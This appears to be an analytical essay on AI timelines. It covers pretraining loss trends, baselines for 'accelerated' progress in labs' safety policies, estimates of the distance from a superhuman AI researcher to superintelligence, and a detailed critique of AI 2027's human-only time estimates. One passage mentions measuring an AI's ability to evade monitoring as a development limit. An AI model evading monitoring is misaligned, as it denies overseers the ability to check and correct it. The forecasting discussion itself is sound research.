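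In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

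Steady growth in compute should have flattened the curve, because in the scaling laws described earlier, each fivefold increase in compute reduces the loss by less than the one before. A steeper curve needs much faster growth in compute, better algorithms or both.

OpenAI's chart does not show how much compute each model used, as Raschka points out, so it cannot separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms. In April, Greenblatt attributed the coming generation of models substantially to larger or better pretraining, and guessed that Anthropic's Mythos had taken about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic has since said that outsiders usually guess too high. In *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, the Chinese outlet 机器之心 (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, often far fewer. That suggests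 better algorithms account for much of the progress at Anthropic, but it does not settle the question for Mythos, and still less for OpenAI.

AI assistance is unlikely to explain a sevenfold change by itself. In Cotra's calculation for Anthropic, algorithms improve 2.5 to 3 times faster, and OpenAI would need a much larger speedup if its compute had kept growing at the same pace. The slow years may also understate what people could do. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, with a loss of about 0.876, in February 2025, and two months later released o3, whose loss was about 0.902. It built its best reasoning model on a weaker base model even though it already knew how to reach a lower loss. Raschka recalls that reinforcement learning was getting most of the attention at the time. Some of the acceleration in 2026 may therefore come from people returning to a part of the work they had neglected.

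Anthropic's curve starts with Claude 1 in 2023 and ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports that the November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their loss values.

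### What loss leaves out

Kaplan published Anthropic's curve while arguing against relying on loss alone, mainly because loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. *Anthropic の研究*, on the Japanese site oaoage (2026), lists the figures Kaplan used, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
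| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Three versions of Claude Sonnet from 2024 and 2025 also have nearly equal losses, but their scores are 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also objects to using loss as a limit on development. A company could change its training set-up or the test format to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. And a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

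The first objection is the most serious for a forecaster. The Epoch index accelerated in 2024, when loss barely changed. A human baseline taken from the loss curve would therefore leave out the biggest human advance of those years and make AI's contribution in 2026 look larger than it was.

### Which years count as normal?

The companies' safety rules have the same problem, because a rule about "accelerated" progress has to specify a normal pace. One example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for dangerous capabilities. According to Cotra's summary of the version that took effect in July 2026, progress counts as dramatically accelerated when Anthropic observes or expects it to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI rather than from more compute or other inputs.

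OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework uses 2024 as its baseline. One sign of its "critical" level of self-improvement is that a model makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months.

Anthropic's wording excludes the slow years before the 2024 acceleration. If its baseline were the pace of 2022 and 2023, the Epoch index would have nearly doubled its speed in 2024 with hardly any help from AI. OpenAI's 2024 baseline is less clear because the pace changed during that year.

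Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold of a twofold research speedup now depends on a small difference in measurement. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic wrote in the private version of the same document that the true figure was plausibly above two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" it. The baseline is too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

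Pachocki's proposal avoids the problem by setting limits at fixed levels of loss, which don't require a judgment about what is normal. Kaplan would add measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up research, though the last again requires a baseline.

The table shows how the choice affects a forecast. It starts from a hypothetical distance that would take ten years to cover at the pace of April 2024 to October 2025. It derives the earlier pace from Epoch AI's 90% acceleration and the later pace from METR's factor of 1.9. The calculation combines an index of all developers with one of Anthropic alone, and assumes that capability points measure distance fairly and that staff and compute keep growing as they did.

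| Baseline period | Relative pace | Years needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 to April 2024 | 0.53 | 19 | Leaves out reasoning models |
| April 2024 to October 2025 | 1 | 10 | May include a one-off gain |
| Since October 2025 | 1.9 | 5.3 | Includes AI's help |
| Since October 2025, less 80% of the acceleration | 1.18 | 8.5 | Relies on METR's guess about AI's share |

The period from mid-2024 to late 2025 is probably the best available baseline. It includes the newer training methods, and for most of it AI contributed little to research. A cautious forecaster would treat ten years as closer to the low end of the range than the middle, because developers can expand reinforcement learning from almost nothing only once.

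The baseline matters much less for a forecast that assumes AI keeps helping as much as it does now. Someone who uses the oldest period as the baseline gets a human-only time of 19 years, but should also find that progress is now 3.6 times faster than it was then. Dividing 19 by 3.6 gives 5.3 years, the same answer as any other baseline. The answer will be wrong if the two figures come from different periods. For example, dividing 19 years by METR's figure of 1.9 gives ten years, almost twice the right answer.

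The error does not cancel out of estimates of how much time the world would gain by keeping AI out of research. If AI's help stays at its present level, the estimated gain is 13.7 years using the oldest baseline, 4.7 years using the middle one and 3.2 years using the corrected recent one.

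## How far is superintelligence from a human-level AI researcher?

Even a perfect measurement of the pace of human research can't give a date for ASI without an estimate of the distance left to cover. Researchers can't measure the distance from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to ASI because neither exists yet, so they have to estimate it from definitions, analogies and guesses.

Even the nearer milestone of automated programming is hard to forecast. The AI Futures Project forecasts it by extrapolating METR's time horizons until they are long enough for an AI to replace a company's programmers. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that one setting in this model, which controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, can move the forecast from 2028 to 2049. The paper suggests that time horizon may be too poorly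 defined for anyone to determine the right value for that setting.

### What counts as superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's later model still requires ASI to have AI 2027's double lead (twice the best professional's lead over the median one), but at "virtually all" cognitive tasks instead of every one. It also has two milestones between the SAR and ASI. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) needs the double lead only in AI research, measured against the staff of the leading AI project. A "top-human-expert-dominating AI" at least matches the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

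*From AGI to ASI*, a June 2026 report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, compares ASI with organisations instead of individuals. It defines ASI as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, and does so perhaps ten times faster. The experts are limited to 2010 technology, because otherwise they could build an ASI and let it solve the problem. The report also considers a stricter test, under which a system counts as ASI if adding a large group of people to it makes almost no difference.

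AIXI is at the far end of the report's scale. It is a mathematical description of an agent that does as well as possible on average across all computable tasks. AIXI proves that there is room above human ability, but no computer can run it, so it doesn't show how far away ASI is.

The DeepMind report treats millions of copies working together as one system, which could make its threshold for superintelligence much easier to reach. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt guesses that a company that has just automated AI research could run 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed, each about as good as the tenth-best human researcher. Together they would do a million person-years of work in a year, compared with 300,000 for 30,000 experts over ten years. If the work divides well, the company could pass the DeepMind test in AI research almost immediately,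 even with no single copy better than the best person. It would still have to do the same in virtually every other field. Under AI 2027's definition, the company would still have nearly the whole distance to superintelligence left to cover.

### Estimates from the brain

The oldest way to estimate how far away human-level AI is is to compare computers with brains. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg estimated how many operations a brain performs each second, and predicted human-level AI for the time when computers could do as many. In 1988 Moravec expected it by 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Cotra's 2020 report instead based its forecast on the compute needed to train an AI. Its median date was 2050, though strictly this was for AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution.

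Davidson's 2023 model replaced the single target with a gap. It estimated how much effective compute must increase for AI to go from doing 20% of the tasks in AI research to doing all of them. As AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up, so AI crosses the later part of the gap faster. With Davidson's settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. The AI Futures Project thinks the brain-based forecasts have done surprisingly well, but those forecasts stop at roughly human level.

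Forecasters still use the brain as a reference point. A common estimate is that it performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 10²⁴ over 30 years of learning. The largest AI training runs have probably used more than 10²⁶, over 100 times as much, without producing a model that can do a top researcher's whole job. If the estimate for the brain is right, much more efficient learning must be possible. But the brain is an example of human intelligence, so we can't use it to estimate how much more compute an AI would need to be far better than the best human.

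### Extending the human range

Another approach is to measure how much effective compute AI needed to get from ordinary to the best human performance, then assume that progress continues at the same rate beyond that. The game of Go is one example.

Redwood Research uses the training record of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. After 15 hours of training, one version had an Elo rating of 2,400, about the level of the 1,000th-best human. The difference between two players' Elo ratings gives the odds that one beats the other. After 40 hours, its rating was 4,000, somewhat above the best human. Compute had grown by a factor of 2.7 (40 ÷ 15), or 0.43 orders of magnitude (OOM).

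Suppose the 1,000th-best player is the median professional. AI 2027's definition then puts superintelligence at Go twice as far above the best player as the best player is above the 1,000th-best. If each further 0.43 OOM brings the same improvement, the program needs another 0.85 OOM, or about seven times as much compute. It would have reached that level after 12 days.

This estimate is probably much too short. Greenblatt warns that progress within one training run can look misleadingly fast, partly because the model's size may be poorly matched to the run's length. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero seems to have needed more compute to cross the same range. The program also searches through possible moves as it plays, and without that search each extra order of magnitude of compute might have improved its play much less.

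To compare Go with other fields, Greenblatt measures ability in standard deviations, assuming it follows a bell curve within each profession. In a profession of 2 million people, a person one standard deviation above the median ranks about 300,000th, a person three above ranks about 2,700th, and a person five above would be slightly better than the profession's best member. The 1,000th-best Go player is about 1.9 standard deviations below the best. At AlphaGo Zero's pace, an OOM of compute therefore adds about four standard deviations of ability.

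Language models have improved more slowly. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 1.2 standard deviations on the American law school admission test, 0.5 on the SAT, 1.0 and 1.4 on two parts of the GRE, and 1.9 on an advanced calculus exam, an average of 1.2. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute, so a tenfold increase was worth between 0.8 and 1.2 standard deviations. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved on the previous model by about one standard deviation in programming contests and on a mathematics exam, with roughly ten times as much effective compute for reinforcement learning.

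Data on human brain size suggest a faster rate. People with larger brains do slightly better on IQ tests, and extrapolating that relationship to a brain ten times the usual size gives two to six standard deviations per OOM. Greenblatt gives this comparison little weight and settles on 1.2 standard deviations per OOM, with very large error bars.

The distance also depends on who counts as the median professional. Greenblatt supposes that, in a field of 2 million people, the median employee of a leading AI company is 1.5 standard deviations above the middle and the best few researchers are 4.5 above it, a gap of 3 standard deviations. The gap between the median of the whole field and the best is about 5. The table shows each gap doubled and converted to OOMs.

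| Median person | Gap to the best | Lead required | OOMs at Greenblatt's rate (1.2 per OOM) | OOMs at the Go rate (4 per OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee of a leading AI company | 3 | 6 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| Member of a field of 2 million | 5 | 10 | 8.3 | 2.5 |

If efficiency kept tripling every year, covering these distances would take 3 to 17 years. The first row is close to the definition of a SIAR, and the second is closer to ASI. The SAR may also start further back in other professions than in AI research. Greenblatt expects the first AI that automates research to be about one standard deviation below the best people in other fields, which would add 0.8 OOM to the 8.3. Since ASI needs the double lead at virtually all tasks, the fields where AI is weakest determine the distance.

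On the other hand, Greenblatt's rate assumes that each OOM also makes AI 1.25 times faster and allows three times as many copies. A developer who used each OOM entirely to make the AI more capable would need fewer OOMs.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, does a similar calculation with ranks. If the median researcher at a leading laboratory ranks 1,000th in the world, the best researcher is a thousandfold better in rank, and a SIAR is a millionfold beyond the best. Greenblatt's alternative estimate is that each OOM improves an AI's rank 20-fold, so the millionfold improvement takes 4.6 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden start from a weaker AI than the SAR and get about 6 OOMs. They then assume, without deriving the number, that reaching superintelligence in every other field takes another four years of progress at recent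 rates, or 4 OOMs.

Another version measures the distance in years. Suppose AI takes two years, at the pace of human research, to go from the level of a company's median employee to that of its best few researchers. If the pace holds, AI needs four more years to lead the best researchers by twice that gap. If AI instead crosses the gap in one year because it has tripled the speed of research, the crossing counts as three years of human research, and the double lead takes six more such years. This is probably the best way to estimate a human-only time, but nobody can use it properly until AI has crossed that range. To estimate how fast AI's research taste will improve, the AI Futures Project uses the nearest available evidence, which is how quickly AI has crossed the human range on various other measures.

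All these methods assume that progress beyond the best human will resemble progress up to that level. In a field of 2 million people, someone six standard deviations above the median would be the best in that field across 500 Earths. Greenblatt thinks human variation probably ends between seven and nine standard deviations above the median, while the ASI in the table's second row is at 15. The best researchers achieve far more than the median researcher, so extra ability does not seem to lose its value within the human range, but it could do so just above it.

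### Estimates from the limits of software

Davidson and Houlden also estimated how much software can improve before it reaches a limit. They start with an AI that can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, all thinking at 30 times human speed. They assume training it takes 10²⁸ operations, 10,000 times their figure for a human lifetime of learning. Its training is therefore 4 OOMs less efficient than a person's, and they widen this to between 2 and 6 OOMs because both numbers are uncertain.

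They then list ways in which learning could be more efficient than it is in people.

| Improvement on human learning | Possible gain |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a brain of the same size | 10 to 100,000× |
| A larger share of time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10× |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300× |
| No need to obey the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100× |
| Combining the best of human genetic variation | 3 to 10× |
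| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30× |
| Direct communication between copies | 3 to 10× |

The first gain comes from the Chinchilla rule, which recommends about 20 pieces of training text per model parameter. A brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, so the rule would call for 2 × 10¹⁵ pieces of data. At one piece a second, a person takes in only 10⁹ in 30 years. If the rule applied to brains, a model could match one with about 4.5 orders of magnitude less training compute, but brains may follow a completely different rule.

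The other entries have less support. The gain from relevant material is based on the fact that even a dedicated expert studies for at most eight hours a day. The gain from genetic variation comes from a rough calculation in which doubling the brain's computation adds 30 IQ points, so 100 points correspond to a tenfold increase in computation. Davidson and Houlden also note that signals travel slowly between distant brain regions and that a synapse can learn only from its neighbours, but they had no way to calculate the gain from removing these constraints.

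Multiplying the lower figures gives about 4 OOMs, and multiplying the upper ones gives 14. Davidson and Houlden reduced the 14 to 10 because it seemed extremely high and they might have counted some gains twice. Adding the 2 to 6 OOMs needed to match human learning gives 6 to 16 OOMs. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* gives a single estimate of about 13 OOMs for software.

Critics object that the upper figures are arbitrary. Nothing in the argument explains why a better learning algorithm could give a gain of 30 times but not 300, or three million, and the known laws of physics barely constrain the answer. Davidson conceded that this entry was especially poorly grounded because it covered every improvement nobody had thought of, and said the method was to ask people for guesses and have others review them. The defence was that some evidence is better than none, and that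 the gap between AI and human learning could have turned out much larger or smaller. This defence is reasonable for the first 2 to 6 OOMs, which compare two estimated quantities, but it gives little support to the rest, where removing 4 OOMs from the top of the range was a matter of taste.

A limit on software matters to a human-only forecast because ASI might lie beyond it, though the limit isn't itself an estimate of where ASI lies. Davidson and Houlden treat every limit from 6 to 16 OOMs as equally likely, and nearly a quarter of that range is below the 8.3 OOMs in the table of human ability. That share would be larger if they measured the limit from the SAR instead of from a weaker AI. Both figures are rough guesses, but together they leave a substantial chance that people could never reach ASI by improving software on fixed hardware.

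Progress could also stall before the limit for other reasons. No software could make a pocket calculator think like a top expert, and ASI may similarly need more hardware than the laboratory has. Further improvements may depend on enormous experiments, or on training data that takes a lot of compute to generate. Some may also work well only at larger scales, and so bring little benefit on the laboratory's present hardware.

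In some of the AI Futures Project's simulations, progress stalls after AI has taken over all the research, and reaching ASI requires more compute. Human researchers with the same hardware would do no better. A forecast that assumes fixed hardware should therefore include some probability that ASI never arrives, which makes an average waiting time meaningless.

### AI capability has no equal units

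Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale with equal units, like the degrees on a thermometer, so nobody can say that one improvement was twice as large as another. This is a problem for anyone who treats progress toward ASI as a distance.

A benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but a gain of ten percentage points may represent much more progress at some levels than at others. METR measures time horizons in minutes, and a minute doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of ability either. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If minutes measured capability, the 426-minute gain between those two versions would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

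The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this absurdity, but its units depend on an assumed S-shaped curve that converts test scores into differences in capability. On a typical benchmark, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. A different curve would give different distances, and Epoch AI found that a straight line with flat ends fitted the data about equally well. If each benchmark could have a differently shaped curve, the scores would show only how the models rank by capability.

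Lewis also suspects that the acceleration in 2024 is partly an illusion. Benchmarks released since then are on average about 1.5 times as sensitive to small differences between models, and many of them test the kind of reasoning that the new models were trained to do. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. If Lewis is right, the rates of progress before and after April 2024 differ less than in Epoch AI's figures, so it matters less which one a forecaster uses.

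The double lead in AI 2027's definition needs equal units too. In Go, twice the gap between the 1,000th-best player and the best could mean any of the following:

- In Elo ratings, it means a player who would beat the best human with odds of 100 million to one.
- In ranks, it means the best player on a million Earths.
- In standard deviations, it means the best player on about 50 billion Earths, if each has 100,000 players.

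The definition doesn't specify which of these counts as superintelligence at Go. Elo measures the odds of winning, but most work isn't a contest. A model that beats another at programming 99.9% of the time has odds of about 1,000 to 1, but it is not a thousand times better at programming.

The brain-based method is mostly unaffected if Lewis is right. A count of operations has a true zero and equal units, so we can still say that a training run used 100 times as many operations as a brain does in a lifetime. Efficiency can be compared in the same way, and Lewis accepts effective compute for this purpose. But ten times the effective compute does not mean ten times the capability. Davidson and Houlden's estimate that software can become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient could therefore be correct, and we still wouldn't know what an AI at that limit could do.

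The human-range method loses more, because its factor of two has no definite meaning. The dates on which AI passed the median person and the best person still hold, because they depend only on order. Rough comparisons of size also hold. Lewis gives the example of democracy, which has no units, although the United States is clearly much closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is. A forecaster can likewise say that ASI is far above the best human.

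The DeepMind threshold is a better definition because outperforming a group of experts only requires a better result than theirs. But nobody is going to assemble tens of thousands of experts and give them ten years and computers from 2010, so forecasters would have to judge by other means whether a system had outperformed them.

A forecast doesn't strictly need a measure with equal units. If a measure had risen predictably for years, and researchers knew what score an ASI would get, they could extend the trend to that score. Unequal units would bend the curve, but the forecast could allow for that. Researchers can find the bends up to the level of the best human by testing people and models. Above that level, except in a few games and other narrow tasks, they don't know what score an ASI would get and have no data on the shape of the curve.

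## How did AI 2027 estimate the human-only time?

Kokotajlo and Lifland had no data on abilities beyond the best human, so in their forecast for AI 2027 they extrapolated from the range of human ability, measured in years of human research, and allowed for diminishing returns. Theirs is the fullest published estimate of the human-only time, but most of it depends on a few guessed numbers.

The forecast follows an imaginary company, OpenBrain, through four milestones.

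| Milestone | What the AI can do | Median human-only years to the next milestone (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of AI research, as well as the company's best coder | 15% chance of 0, otherwise 4 (1.5 to 10) |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | The whole job of the best human AI researcher | 19 (2.3 to 380) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | AI research, with a lead over the best researcher twice as large as the best researcher's lead over the company's median one | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) |
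| ASI | Every cognitive task, with the same double lead, measured across each whole profession | – |

For the coder, the SAR and the SIAR, OpenBrain must also be able to run 30 copies for each of its human researchers, with each copy finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the best person. These requirements greatly affect how much AI speeds up research, but they barely affect the human-only estimates.

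Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the SIAR's lead in doublings. If the best researcher's work is worth five times the median researcher's, a SIAR's work must be worth 25 times the best researcher's, because its lead is two fivefold steps.

### From superhuman coder to SAR

Kokotajlo and Lifland imagined four situations OpenBrain might be in, gave each a probability, and guessed how long people would need. They did not fit this estimate to any trend.

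| Situation | Probability | Human-only years (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| The coder is already an SAR, or very nearly | 15% | 0 |
| It lacks skills that take no more compute to train than the coder did | 25% | 2 (1 to 4) |
| It lacks skills that take more compute to train | 30% | 5 (2 to 15) |
| Researchers have to solve a scientific problem first | 30% | 5 (2 to 15) |

AI 2027 includes the 15% because people have been bad at predicting which skills will be hard to automate. A great scientist may differ from a great engineer mainly in knowledge. If so, a superhuman coder might already have most of what it needs to be a great scientist.

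If skills are missing, engineers would build new training environments where a model might learn to manage a team of coders, replicate a published paper, or predict an experiment's result. This could take much more compute than training the coder did, for example if teams of agents had to work on large projects for the equivalent of years. OpenBrain can't add compute in this thought experiment, so its staff would first have to make training more efficient.

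In the last situation, engineering isn't enough. Tests can check code, but it is much harder to check whether a piece of research contributed anything, and research may also require learning from very few examples. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought people would need years, but not decades, to solve such a problem, because game-playing AI got past similar barriers in about a decade.

Weighting the three non-zero situations by their probabilities does give a median of about 4 years, but the upper end of the interval is closer to 12 years than 10. Including the 15% chance of zero lowers the median to about 3.4 years. Elsewhere in the same forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland put the upper end at 20 years.

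The estimate also assumes that OpenBrain has its coder by March 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that most obstacles big enough to stop people from building an SAR in 2027 would also have stopped them from building the coder. That argument is weaker if the coder arrives later, because slower progress would suggest that the obstacles are larger.

On the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said the estimates of human-only years were probably the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know even how to ask about them. Kokotajlo had ideas for some of the numbers, and Lifland roughly extrapolated from them to the later milestones.

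The SAR may also be harder to build than its name suggests. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (Newman, 2025) took "AI researcher" to mean someone with that job title, and objected that developing a model involves many other kinds of work. Greenblatt replied that an SAR would have to beat people at basically everything except vision. Newman accepted this reading in a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, but pointed out that people would then have to build something close to a generally superhuman AI without an SAR's help. Newman thought 1.5 to 10 years was unreasonably short for this, while Greenblatt thought the forecast's human-only times were, if anything, somewhat too long.

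### From SAR to SIAR

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate this gap with a formula based on the growth model described earlier, except that r now counts doublings in the value of an AI's work as a researcher instead of doublings in efficiency.

Suppose that people have done 10 years of research by the time an AI matches OpenBrain's median researcher, and that they need 5 more to reach the SAR. The total has grown from 10 years to 15, or by a factor of 1.5. The SIAR is twice as far above the SAR as the SAR is above the median researcher, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more:

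15 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 33.75

People have already done 15 of those years, which leaves 18.75, or about 19. More generally, if S is the amount of research behind the median-level AI and x is the number of years from there to the SAR,

years from SAR to SIAR = (S + x) × ((S + x) ÷ S)² − (S + x)

If x is 10 instead of 5, the total doubles on the way to the SAR and has to double twice more, so the SIAR takes 20 × 2² − 20 = 60 years, more than three times as long as when x is 5.

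The formula doesn't contain r because, as long as r stays constant, twice the improvement takes twice as many doublings of effort, whatever the value of r. Kokotajlo and Lifland later calculated r to check whether their guesses were reasonable. They assumed that replacing median researchers with the best ones would make research about five times faster, which is 2.32 doublings. Going from 10 years of research to 15 is 0.58 of a doubling, so r is 2.32 ÷ 0.58, or about 4. Going from 10 to 20 is one doubling, so r is about 2.3.

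They compared these values with Davidson's estimates of 2 in 2022 and 1.2 in newer work, and concluded that 4 was high but "not wildly off". The AI Futures Project later gave the values in AI 2027's model as 2.77 and 1.56. The same arithmetic gives similar values if the best researchers are only 3.25 times as productive as the median, the ratio Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey found for just the skill of choosing experiments.

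The 5 years are based on the previous gap, the 4 years between the superhuman coder and the SAR. Kokotajlo and Lifland added to this because a median-level AI researcher would probably arrive slightly before the coder. They thought it would come up to three months earlier, which they converted to as much as three years of human work. But they also estimated that the coder would speed up research fivefold, and at that rate three months would be only 15 months of human work. Correcting this makes little difference, since with x at 4.6 years instead of 5, the SIAR takes 16.5 years instead of 19.

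The wide range for x matters much more. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave x an 80% interval of 1 to 25 years. The formula turns 1 year into 2.3 and 25 years into 394, close to the ends of their published interval, 2.3 to 380. The published interval therefore reflects only their uncertainty about x, not any doubt about the 10 years or the formula.

Three outside professional forecasters gave a combined median of 11.5 years for the same gap, with an interval of 1.75 to 27 years. In the formula, 11.5 years corresponds to an x of 3.6, so their median is not far from Kokotajlo and Lifland's. The upper ends differ much more, since the forecasters' 27 years corresponds to an x of only 6.3.

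The forecasters gave a lower figure even though their company expected AI to develop much more slowly than AI 2027 describes. FutureSearch's *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025) argues that real experiments can take weeks, months or years, which slows research however good the researchers are. The two positions are compatible because slow experiments limit how much AI can shorten the work, and the forecasters expected AI to shorten this gap by less.

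### From SIAR to ASI

Two differences remain between a SIAR and ASI, and Kokotajlo and Lifland expressed both as fractions of the jump from SAR to SIAR.

First, ASI needs a double lead over a whole profession, whose median member is weaker than OpenBrain's. AI 2027 guessed that this takes slightly less than one jump. Second, ASI has to excel at every cognitive task, for which AI 2027 guessed another half a jump. It put the total at 1.25 jumps, then raised it to 1.5, giving an expected increase in r as the reason. It presumably meant a decrease, since a higher r would make the jump easier, and elsewhere the forecast expects r to fall.

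In the example with 10 and 5 years, the jump from SAR to SIAR multiplied the research total by 2.25, from 15 years to 33.75. Kokotajlo and Lifland don't work the example any further, but their method would multiply the total by 2.25 one and a half times more:

33.75 × 2.25^1.5 = 114

Subtracting the 33.75 years already done leaves about 80 years. AI 2027 gives a median of 95 years because it drew both x and the number of jumps at random many times and took the middle result. That result can differ from the one you get by putting the two medians into the formula.

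The half jump for breadth has the least support. A reader of Newman's critique said the step needed more argument, given its importance to the conclusion. Lifland replied that working independently for long periods on varied research problems should develop skills that transfer to other fields, and that an AI that learns from few examples could quickly pick up whatever knowledge it lacked. Lifland agreed that the forecast had not justified this thoroughly and said they hadn't got around to it. If breadth took a full jump, the total would be 2 instead of 1.5, and the 80 years would become 137.

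It is also strange to imagine people doing this research. They would have to improve a SIAR that was already much better than they were at improving such systems, and they couldn't ask it what to try next.

### Why the range reaches a million years

The uncertainty compounds because a slow step from the median-level AI to the SAR makes every later jump larger, and the number of jumps is also uncertain, with an 80% interval of 0.3 to 7.5. The table applies the formula to different values for that step and for the number of jumps.

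| Years from median-level AI to SAR | SAR to SIAR | SIAR to ASI, 0.3 jumps | SIAR to ASI, 1.5 jumps | SIAR to ASI, 7.5 jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 4.4 | 42 |
| 5 | 19 | 9.3 | 80 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 60 | 41 | 560 | 2.6 million |
| 25 | 394 | 480 | 18,000 | 62 billion |

The bottom right figure is more than four times the age of the universe. That case is extreme, but a simulation using Kokotajlo and Lifland's distributions and formula gives about a one in five chance that the step from SIAR to ASI takes more than 10,000 years.

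Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the upper end of their interval, a million years, was probably too high. They kept it because software progress on fixed hardware could conceivably slow down that much before reaching ASI.

The figure also depends on the research staff never growing. If the staff grew by 10% a year from the time of the SIAR, they could do 95 years' worth of work in 24 years and a million years' worth in 120. This assumes that the extra people wouldn't duplicate one another's work or need more computing power, and both assumptions are doubtful. Still, an estimate of a million years for a fixed staff is not a forecast that humanity would need that long.

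### Adding up the gaps

Newman added the medians and got "well over a century" for the whole path to ASI, but admitted that the method was probably invalid. The medians add up to about 117 years (3.4 + 19 + 95).

Suppose a project has two independent stages, each equally likely to take 1, 2 or 30 years. Each stage has a median of 2 years, so adding the medians gives 4 years. But the median for the whole project is 31 years, because there is a five in nine chance that at least one stage takes 30. Adding the medians would work if both stages always took the same time. Lifland mentioned a case of this kind from a later forecast, in which the median dates for two milestones were three years apart but the median time between them was about 1.25 years.

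The gaps in AI 2027 are partly linked, because Kokotajlo and Lifland gave x a correlation of 0.8 with the time from coder to SAR, and x also affects both later gaps. Adding the medians therefore causes less error than in the example with independent stages. Simulating the whole path with their distributions gives a median of roughly 135 years, fairly close to the sum.

### Where the estimate is weakest

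Newman's main complaint was that the estimate relies on a chain of guesses, with few independent ways to check any of them, so the result deserves less confidence than any single guess. Some of the guesses affect the result much more than others.

Kokotajlo and Lifland call the 10 years of earlier research a quick estimate. They count it in years of research at the 2025 level, but then add the years from the median-level AI to the SAR without converting them. That is correct only if the research staff is no larger in 2027 than in 2025. Ho and Whitfill estimated that OpenAI's staff grew 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, all the company's past work equals only 1.2 years of work at its current size. Using 1.2 instead of 10 in the formula raises the time from SAR to SIAR from 19 years to about 160, and lowers the implied r from 4 to about 1. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI is also about 1,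 although they measured efficiency rather than the value of an AI's work.

If the count covers the wider field instead, and that field's staff grows 20% a year, the past work amounts to 5.5 years and the SIAR takes 28 years. More past work would shorten the gap, but never below 10 years, because each of the two further steps must take at least as long as the original 5 years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland expected r to fall as AI approached the limits of intelligence, but treated it as constant because they thought the effect would be small over a short time. However, diminishing returns depend on the total amount of research done, not on how quickly it is done. AI might do the research in a short time, but in the worked example the total still grows more than sevenfold between the SAR and ASI. If r fell by half at the SAR and stayed there, the SIAR would take 61 years instead of 19, and the step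 from SIAR to ASI would take about 790 years instead of 80.

**The distribution of researchers' ability.** Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that ability follows a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve, so their formula measures leads in doublings. In ordinary units, a best researcher worth five median researchers would have a lead of four, and a SIAR would need a further lead of eight, making it worth 13 median researchers. It would then be only 2.6 times as good as the best researcher instead of 25 times, and people could build it in about 4 years instead of 19. Kokotajlo and Lifland considered ordinary units but rejected them as a worse fit for the distribution of researchers' ability.

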